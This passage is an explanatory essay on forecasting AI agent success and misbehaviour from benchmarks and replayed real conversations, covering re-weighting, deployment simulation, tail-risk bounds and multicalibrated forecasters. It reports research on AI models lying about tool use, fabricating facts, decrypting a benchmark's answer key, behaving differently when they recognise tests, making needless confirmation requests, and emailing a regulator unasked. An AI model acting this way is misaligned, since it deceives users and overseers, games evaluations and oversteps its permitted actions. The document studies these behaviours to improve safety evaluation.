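1. Sort the benchmark's tasks into kinds, using features that are visible before the agent starts.
2. Calculate the agent's pass rate for each kind.
3. Find out what share of the firm's own work belongs to each kind, ideally by sampling real jobs.
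4. Multiply each pass rate by the matching share and add up the results.

Statisticians call this direct standardization. The new estimate is Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the pass rate on tasks of kind k and wₖ is that kind's share of the firm's work.

Suppose 350 of the 500 public tasks are easy, meaning they would take a programmer less than an hour, and the other 150 are hard. The agent passed about 95% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones, which gives the overall score of 80%. A rival agent passed 85% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. The firm estimates that only 20% of its own jobs are easy.

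| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark mix (70% easy) | Firm's mix (20% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 95% | 45% | 80% | 55% |
| Rival | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 65% |

The first agent scores higher than the second on the benchmark's mix of tasks but lower on the firm's. Both score 75% when 60% of the tasks are easy, so a shift of ten percentage points from the benchmark's mix toward the firm's would erase the first agent's lead. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes calculating the size of this shift for any pair of agents to measure how fragile a lead is. An agent that does better on every kind of task keeps its lead under any mix.

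A similar reversal happened in *Dual Exam* (2026), a benchmark that scored ten agent configurations on 1,088 items. Tasks set in the physical world make up 48% of the overall score only because the benchmark contains more of them. *Dual Exam* also reports results with the physical, digital, social and scientific domains weighted equally, which moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second. GPT-6 Astra comes first either way. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), a study of 19 language-model benchmarks, reports that cutting back over-represented subjects substantially changed scores on benchmarks where models' performance varied across subjects, but had little effect on the others.

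Equal weights can also make an average misleading. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge with a safe two-metre span and a dangerous eight-metre one. The average span is five metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average length of span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, if users' tasks are spread evenly over the whole range, a benchmark that tests each gap in a model's knowledge once will understate how often those tasks land in the large gaps. People who know where a model is weak can do those tasks themselves, which leaves the model with a mix it handles better.

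When agents have nearly equal scores, sampling error is often a bigger obstacle to ranking them than the task mix. Huang gave every code repository equal weight and compared the ten highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified in all 45 pairs. An agent won a pair if it led by at least two percentage points and the 95% interval for its lead excluded zero. Five pairs had a clear winner whatever the weighting, one pair's result depended on the weighting, and 39 had no clear winner.

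Re-weighting can also make an estimate less precise. The firm's 55% depends mainly on the 150 hard tasks, so its 95% interval is about 6.4 points either way, nearly twice as wide as the original.

The new estimate helps explain why the agent passed only 9 of the 20 tasks in the firm's own trial. If the trial had the firm's usual mix of four easy tasks and 16 hard ones, the expected number of passes was 11, and the agent would pass nine or fewer about a quarter of the time. The firm may just have a smaller share of easy tasks than the benchmark, without its code being unusually difficult for the agent.

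The 55% figure is the chance of success on a job picked at random from the firm's work, but the engineers already know that the billing migration is hard. They should use the success rate for hard tasks instead. That rate is 45% for the first agent, which is well below the break-even point, and 60% for the rival, which is exactly at it.

### What has to stay the same within a kind

Re-weighting changes how much each kind of task counts toward the average, but not the success rate within each kind. It is therefore correct only if the agent succeeds as often on, say, hard tasks in real use as on hard tasks in the benchmark. Researchers need similar conditions to apply experimental results from one group of people to another. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) requires that the effect in each subgroup be the same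 in both populations, and that everyone in the target population had some chance of being in the experiment.

The first condition fails when the kinds are too coarse. Suppose half of the 150 hard tasks are bug fixes, which the agent passes 80% of the time, and half are migrations, which it passes 10% of the time. Its average on hard tasks is then 45%. If all the firm's hard jobs are migrations, its expected pass rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10% = 27%, about half the re-weighted estimate.

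Reynolds constructs a similar case from employment law, in which an AI tool drafts memos and lawyers review them. After review, 1 in 200 memos on termination clauses still has a substantive defect, compared with 18 in 200 memos on how much notice a dismissed worker should get. The combined rate is 4.75%, which is almost ten times the rate for the first kind of memo and about half the rate for the second. Both kinds fit naturally under the label "employment law", so a firm using that label could easily miss the need to separate them.

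Separating bug fixes from migrations would correct the firm's estimate, but billing migrations may differ from other migrations, and undocumented billing systems from documented ones, so the reference class problem recurs within each kind. Each further division also leaves fewer results per kind. If the firm divides the 500 tasks into 50 equal kinds, each has ten tasks, and an 80% pass rate on ten tasks is uncertain by about 25 points either way. Shrinkage would make these rates more stable, but the firm would again have to judge how alike the kinds are.

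Even a single question may be too broad a category to have one success rate. *Position* (2025) reports that small open models' success rates on the same question differed between natural phrasings by an average of 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the question.

Conditions can differ too, even when the task is the same. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the taps and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a one-megabyte program that repeated them without reading the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the program passed 71.1% of the tasks, slightly more than the model it copied. On DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen vary, the program passed 6.9% and the model passed 45.7%. Sorting OSWorld's tasks by kind would not have predicted the program's drop, because tasks of every kind had a fixed starting state.

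If a benchmark has no tasks of some kind, it gives no success rate for that kind to re-weight. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) had AI models match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% were management tasks and 0.3% were legal tasks, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe and check.

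A firm can still put limits on its estimate. Suppose the benchmark covers 80% of the firm's jobs, and the agent's re-weighted pass rate on those is 55%. The overall pass rate must then be between 44%, if the agent fails all the other jobs, and 64%, if it passes them all. To narrow the range, the firm has to test the agent on some of those other jobs.

### Weighting safety failures by what people ask

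Re-weighting also works for misbehaviour. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. The paper argues that this share is not the probability of an unsafe response in use, partly because some dangerous topics come up far more often than others.

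To illustrate this, Yu and colleagues took the rates at which 20 models refused harmful requests on a benchmark called AIR 2024. They multiplied each failure rate (the share of requests that the model did not refuse) by how often the topic occurs in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Two of the models show what happens:

| Topic | Share of real queries | Claude 3 Opus: refusals | Llama 3 8B: refusals | Claude 3 Opus: failures per 100,000 queries | Llama 3 8B: failures per 100,000 queries |
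|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
| All four | 6.91% | 85.1% (simple average) | 82.9% (simple average) | 2,000 | 1,368 |

Llama 3 8B refused sexual and violent requests at almost the same rate, but its estimated failures on sexual content are seven times as frequent because people ask for it far more often.

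Yu and colleagues write that this method preserves the ranking of the models. It does so within each topic, because it multiplies every model's failure rate there by the same number, but it can change the ranking by total. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the other model on three of the four topics and on a simple average of all four, yet its estimated total is nearly 50% higher. Both models date from 2024, so these figures can't be used to judge current models, but the same reversal can happen with any two models that are weak on different topics.

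The totals are not enough to show which of the two is safer. More than 90% of Claude 3 Opus's total comes from sexual content, and a simple count gives a reply to a request for erotica the same weight as one that helps someone hurt themselves. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by severity as well as frequency. They also caution that WildChat's users may not be typical and that the estimates are rough. The assumption about kinds also matters here, because if real requests for sexual content are milder than the benchmark's, a model may answer many of them harmlessly, and the calculation would count those answers as failures.

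Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm, which combines the number of conversations, the severity of the scenario and the shortfall in the response, was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol.

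The difference comes from how many teenagers use each product. Yu and colleagues assumed a 59% share for OpenAI's product and 3% for Anthropic's, which gave about 46,200 such conversations a month for OpenAI and 2,300 for Anthropic. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations reverses the order, giving about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A health authority deciding which company to approach first needs the total, while a parent deciding which chatbot a child may use needs the figure per conversation.

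## Forecasting behaviour from samples of real use

Yu and colleagues had to combine failure rates from one source with topic frequencies from another. A company whose AI system is already in use can instead draw a random sample of its users' requests. The sample contains each kind of request in roughly its real proportion, so the company doesn't have to sort the requests by kind and re-weight them. OpenAI has used such samples to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and has compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

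### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in place of the old one.
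3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a grader, which is itself an AI model, count each tracked kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the rate at which it misbehaved when answering messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. This forecast assumes that people will keep asking for similar things and that replaying old messages works like the real service.

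The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a search. They registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. In April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered a second set, which is the one they report. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

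### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 15. It reports a median error of 1.5, with most forecasts within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

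That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Predicting changes is a harder test for the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the challenging prompts for 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt. Leaving out those ties narrows the simulation's lead to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, and counting all 27 changes, regardless of size, narrows it to 20 against 16.

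The simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall, and the simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. The study reports that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a no-change forecast had to be badly wrong in those categories, and nobody can identify them before release.

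The averages hide some striking successes and failures. The rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

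Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the study found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. But it is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many rarer ones such a search would miss.

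### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 also replay its own conversations. If r(A → B) is the misbehaviour rate when model A answers messages sent to model B, the forecast's total error splits into two factors:

real rate / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [real rate / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

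In the first factor, the model and the messages are the same, so any gap comes from the replay environment. In the second, only the messages differ. The two factors can partly cancel if one pushes the forecast up and the other down.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service's, a problem they have since corrected. In this case at least, matching the configuration mattered more than matching the mix of tasks.

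The messages might matter more after a bigger change than the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which came out about three months apart and did similar jobs. Rates also changed from week to week while a single model was in service, and in the typical category these changes were larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. Williams and colleagues conclude that sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

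Replaying is hardest for agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original job. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI staff had given Codex. A detector shown one real and one simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original job's record, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. To rehearse its migration safely, the billing firm would similarly need a dated copy of the database and harmless stand-ins for the systems connected to it.

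### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. They date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

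Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times those in the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they report across all misalignment categories, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of it. The weakness is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% consist of only a greeting.

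WildChat does better at ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the responses for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios for another, including some that try to tempt it into deception or sabotage. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. If Petri's score mostly reflects ordinary faults, the agreement gives no reassurance about rare, serious misbehaviour.

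### Tests that models can recognise

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. They also searched the reasoning it wrote during that work for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

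| Source of the record | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

Across all the traditional tests, including three more that measure ability, the detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests. This held for SWE-bench even though its tasks are genuine problem reports. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

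Real and simulated use matched closely in this comparison partly because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so everything before the final reply was real text. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style, and the comparison doesn't test for that.

Models can sometimes recognise a test from the task itself, even when the simulated environment is convincing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took ordinary coding tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code and reran them in a simulated environment. Models asked to distinguish the simulations from the originals did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still identified tasks in the same environment as tests when those tasks offered a chance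 to sabotage safety research.

Souly and colleagues think a model's suspicion that it is being tested may sometimes be unavoidable, because few people yet give AI systems work with such high stakes. They add that the model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide if it would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. The problem arises when models are often suspicious in the test but rarely in real use.

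Extra effort narrows the gap in realism between tests and real use but does not close it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a Petri scenario and choose the most realistic version. The share of pairs in which the model judged the test more realistic than a real conversation rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. A test that the model could not tell from real use would score 50%.

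### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A detector that labels every test correctly shows that tests and real use are different classes of task, and that the model could treat them differently. It doesn't show that the model misbehaves less in one than in the other. A model can also notice a test without saying so. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while working on SWE-bench, but it identified every record as a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals that separate tests from real use in six open models, but these signals barely predicted when a model would say that it was in a test.

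To measure how a model's beliefs about a task affect its behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only those beliefs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with the model having behaved better because it recognised tests, though suppressing the features may have changed other things too.

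Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, citing one experiment in which stated awareness had little effect on open models and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that the opposite effect is also possible, because a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

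Recognising a test can also inflate a model's ability score. Heidari and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers to some questions in a web-search benchmark, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two of 1,266 problems. Those two passes don't measure how well the model searches, though they are too few to change the score noticeably.

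Comparing realistic tests with obvious ones also doesn't establish whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, since making a test more realistic usually changes the task. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made tests more realistic, measured misbehaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator unasked, in scenarios where it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The realistic versions no longer combined those two conditions. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along with harm hidden in routine work that it had refused when the request was blunt. The differences in the tasks could explain both changes without any effect from the models' beliefs about being tested.

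The tasks behind a safety score may also differ from real ones in being recognisable as tests. At present, the size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on the model and the task.

### Failures too rare to appear

A sample from real use can miss rare failures even if it matches real use perfectly. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, the chance that at least one failure appears in a sample of a million is

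1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

So nine such samples in ten would contain no failure at all.

A sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so zero failures in n trials rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to their 100,000 WildChat conversations, where a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

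If the billing firm ran 20 rehearsals without losing a record, it could rule out only failure rates above about 15%. The $20,000 backup is worth buying unless the probability of failure is below 4%, and the firm would need about 75 rehearsals without a loss to show that from rehearsals alone. The rehearsals would also have to resemble the real migration. If they all used the same copy of the database, the 4% limit would apply only to migrations of that copy.

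Any sample can bound the failure rate only for the kind of use it was drawn from. If a million ordinary chats contain no failures, that puts an upper bound on the failure rate in similar chats, but it is almost no evidence about an agent with access to a company's bank account. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles from about 3/n to about 6/n, where n is the number of chats.

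Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed their search for new misbehaviour would reliably catch only kinds that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a threshold of 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high as 3/n. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day could have 5,000 failures daily.

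To study rarer failures, researchers have to make them more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this with deliberately unsafe versions of a model. Suppose an unsafe version gives a harmful answer to a question once in 100 attempts, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to produce those answers. The original's rate is then 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 million, and a few thousand attempts with the unsafe version are enough to estimate it. This rate applies only to that question. It doesn't account for how often users will ask the question, or for rare situations that nobody thought to include.

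### Testing the people who make the forecasts

OpenAI's study tests its forecasters as well as its models. Chan, at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, had proposed something similar in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of some tests, predicts the results of others without running them, and is scored on accuracy. Chan reasons that a developer who can't predict how a model will do on further tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the world.

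Chan's main example is an imagined licensing system. A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator writes new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The developer then predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task, under supervision so that it can't run the new tests first. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

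Doing better than chance is too weak a test, though. If the model succeeds at 90% of the new tasks, a developer that predicts success every time is right 90% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. The GPT-5.4 forecasts show why such a comparison is needed, since they looked accurate until Williams and colleagues compared them with the previous model's rates.

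Chan also raises doubts about the proposal. A developer unsure whether its tests generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions. A regulator that punished developers for underestimating danger would encourage them to exaggerate it, so Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the number. If nobody can predict test results well, scoring each developer separately would reveal little.

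OpenAI went further than this proposal in one respect by checking its forecasts against real use rather than another set of tests. But the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half the true rate. Outsiders can't easily check for this because the conversations are private. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't publish and which may be harder to read in future models.

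Past conversations can't contain requests that nobody had yet thought to make. If a new model can operate a bank account, people will start asking it to, but messages sent to its predecessor will include few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from a series of similar models, do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The billing firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can learn a good deal about next year's routine work by replaying last year's coding jobs on each new version of the agent, but those jobs do not include a billing migration.

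## Forecasting many tasks at once

A firm that gives an agent thousands of jobs can check its forecasts against thousands of results. That is why Roth and Tolbert consider the reference class problem tractable for many forecasts at once, though not for a single case such as Alfred's.

Making many forecasts doesn't necessarily make the reference class problem worse. Roth and Tolbert imagine a hospital that predicts which of its thousands of patients will soon be readmitted and sends nurses to the homes of those most at risk. If two equally accurate models disagreed about many patients, the choice of model would arbitrarily decide who got a nurse. Roth and Tolbert show that this situation need not last, because the hospital can use the disagreement to find where at least one of the models is wrong.

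### Matching the results in many classes

Call any rule or program that gives each task a probability of success a forecaster. A forecaster is consistent with a reference class S if

|average forecast over S − success rate over S| ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted error. Suppose ε is 0.05 and an agent resolves 70% of refund requests. A forecaster is consistent with that class if its forecasts for refund requests average between 65% and 75%, however much they vary from one request to the next.

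Consistency with one class is a weak requirement. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts match the community's average, but the lender turns away the members who would have repaid. To prevent this kind of discrimination, the paper proposes multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match the average outcome in every class in a large collection, including overlapping ones. The original definition also applies at each forecast level, so within every class, about 80% of the cases forecast at 80% must succeed. Roth and Tolbert use a simpler definition, consistency with every class in the collection, but they allow classes based on the forecasts themselves.

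A multicalibrated forecaster doesn't have to choose between overlapping classes, but multicalibration may not determine the probability of a single case. In the rodeo example, one of the ten scouts and one of the three Canadians failed to pay. A forecaster can give Alfred any probability from 0 to 1 and still match both averages by adjusting its forecasts for the others.

No forecaster can be consistent with every possible class unless it predicts every result perfectly, because once the results are in, anyone can gather the failures into a class for which the forecasts were too high. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only classes that are reasonably large and that a forecaster could have identified from the information available. This makes multicalibration easier to check than Salmon's homogeneity, which has to hold under every relevant division. The number of results needed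 grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so checking a million classes takes only about twice as many results as checking a thousand. Checking rare classes takes many more results.

The choice of classes in the collection affects how accurate the forecasts are. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, forecast whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. One forecaster, already corrected topic by topic, gave a set of computer-security answers an average probability of 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. But among answers where the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The forecaster had given both groups about 76%. Adding classes based on the reasoning reduced the forecasters' squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%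 on four benchmarks.

### How a disagreement exposes an error

Two forecasters can be consistent with all the same classes and still disagree about many individual tasks. The procedure for correcting them comes from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*:

1. Find the tasks on which the two forecasts differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a chosen share of all tasks, stop.
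2. Separate the tasks on which the first forecaster is higher from those on which the second is higher. At least one of these groups contains half or more of the disputed tasks.
3. Compare each forecaster's average with the success rate in each group, and pick the forecaster and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups.
4. Add Δ, the success rate minus the average forecast, to each of that forecaster's predictions for the group.
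5. Go back to step 1.

The second step prevents disagreements in opposite directions from cancelling out. Within each group, the two forecasters' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one of those averages must be more than ε/2 away from the group's actual success rate.

The procedure must end because each correction reduces the forecaster's squared error by a definite amount. Let f be a forecast and y the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For one task, the correction reduces the squared error by

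(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The average of y − f over the group is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the group makes up a share μ of all tasks, the forecaster's overall squared error falls by μΔ². Each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. The procedure stops only when the forecasters nearly agree on nearly all tasks.

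### An example with 10,000 support tickets

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 customer support tickets and resolves 7,000 of them. Two forecasters had estimated the probability that it would resolve each ticket. The first averaged 74% and the second 68%, so with ε at 0.05, both are consistent with the class of all tickets. They made the same forecasts for 8,000 tickets. For the other 2,000, the first forecaster gave 80% and the second gave 50%. The agent resolved 1,100 of those, or 55%.

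| On the 2,000 disputed tickets | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 50% |
| Success rate | 55% | 55% |
| Δ | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Fall in overall squared error if corrected | 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 | 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005 |

The first forecaster has the larger error, so its forecast for these tickets drops to 55%. The two forecasts are now five points apart, which is within the permitted error, so the procedure stops. Averaging the original forecasts would have given 65%, which is ten points too high. Chance can't plausibly explain the first forecaster's error, because a success rate measured on 2,000 tickets has a standard error of only about one point.

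Correcting the forecasts for one class can create an error in another. Suppose the 2,000 tickets were among 5,000 account questions, and the first forecaster's average for all 5,000 had been exactly right. Lowering 2,000 of those forecasts by 25 points makes the average for account questions ten points too low. To correct this, the firm has to raise all 5,000 forecasts by ten points, which reduces the overall squared error by another 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The forecasts for the disputed tickets are then ten points too high, so the firm makes smaller and smaller corrections until both averages are within the permitted error.

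A firm can also correct a forecaster without a second one. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a class of tasks. If the class is large enough and the average forecast for it is far enough from the average result, the model is corrected. The same stored results can be used to check a very large number of challenges, provided the procedure adds a little random noise to its measurements. The noise keeps the corrections from merely fitting chance patterns in those results.

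### Tests on real data

The procedure can finish much faster than the theory guarantees. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran it 4,517 times on pairs of forecasters for outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending (*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, 2025). It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

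However, Behzad and colleagues counted two forecasts as disagreeing only if they were more than 20 points apart. By that standard, forecasts of 52% and 70% for the billing migration would agree, even though the firm should hire the contractor at 52% and use the agent at 70%. A firm that needs closer agreement has to set a smaller ε and collect more results.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 results would be enough to bring two fairly accurate forecasters within five points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The estimate is rough because the formula leaves out constant factors. It doesn't depend on how complicated the forecasters are or how much they know about each case.

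### What the guarantee requires

The results must come from the work the firm wants to forecast, and they must not be the ones it used to build the forecasters. The firm can use benchmark results to correct forecasts for other tasks from the same source as the benchmark, but not for support tickets. Acting on the forecasts can also prevent the firm from collecting more results. If the firm believes the second forecaster and gives the 2,000 disputed tickets to its staff, it will never learn that the agent would have resolved 55% of them. It could avoid this by still sending the agent a random sample of such tickets.

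The guarantee also lapses if the agent or the task mix changes. Suppose half the disputed tickets are password problems, of which the agent resolves 80%, and half are billing complaints, of which it resolves 30%, for an average of 55%. If password problems later make up three-quarters of the group, the success rate rises to 67.5%, while the two forecasters still say 55% and 50%. A new version of the agent could have the same effect even if the tickets stayed the same. The two forecasters would still agree, so the firm would notice the error only by checking new results. Such checks have to be frequent, because OpenAI's misbehaviour rates changed from week to week even while one model was in service.

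Even under stable conditions, agreement between forecasters does not establish the probability for any one case. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a weather record that contains only dates and whether it rained. Perhaps every day had a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps half the days, chosen at random in advance, were certain to be wet and the rest certain to be dry. Nobody could tell from the record which was true. Similarly, the 55% success rate on the disputed tickets doesn't show whether the agent had a 55% chance on each ticket or was certain to succeed on some and fail on the rest. The firm could investigate by running the agent several times on copies of the tickets.

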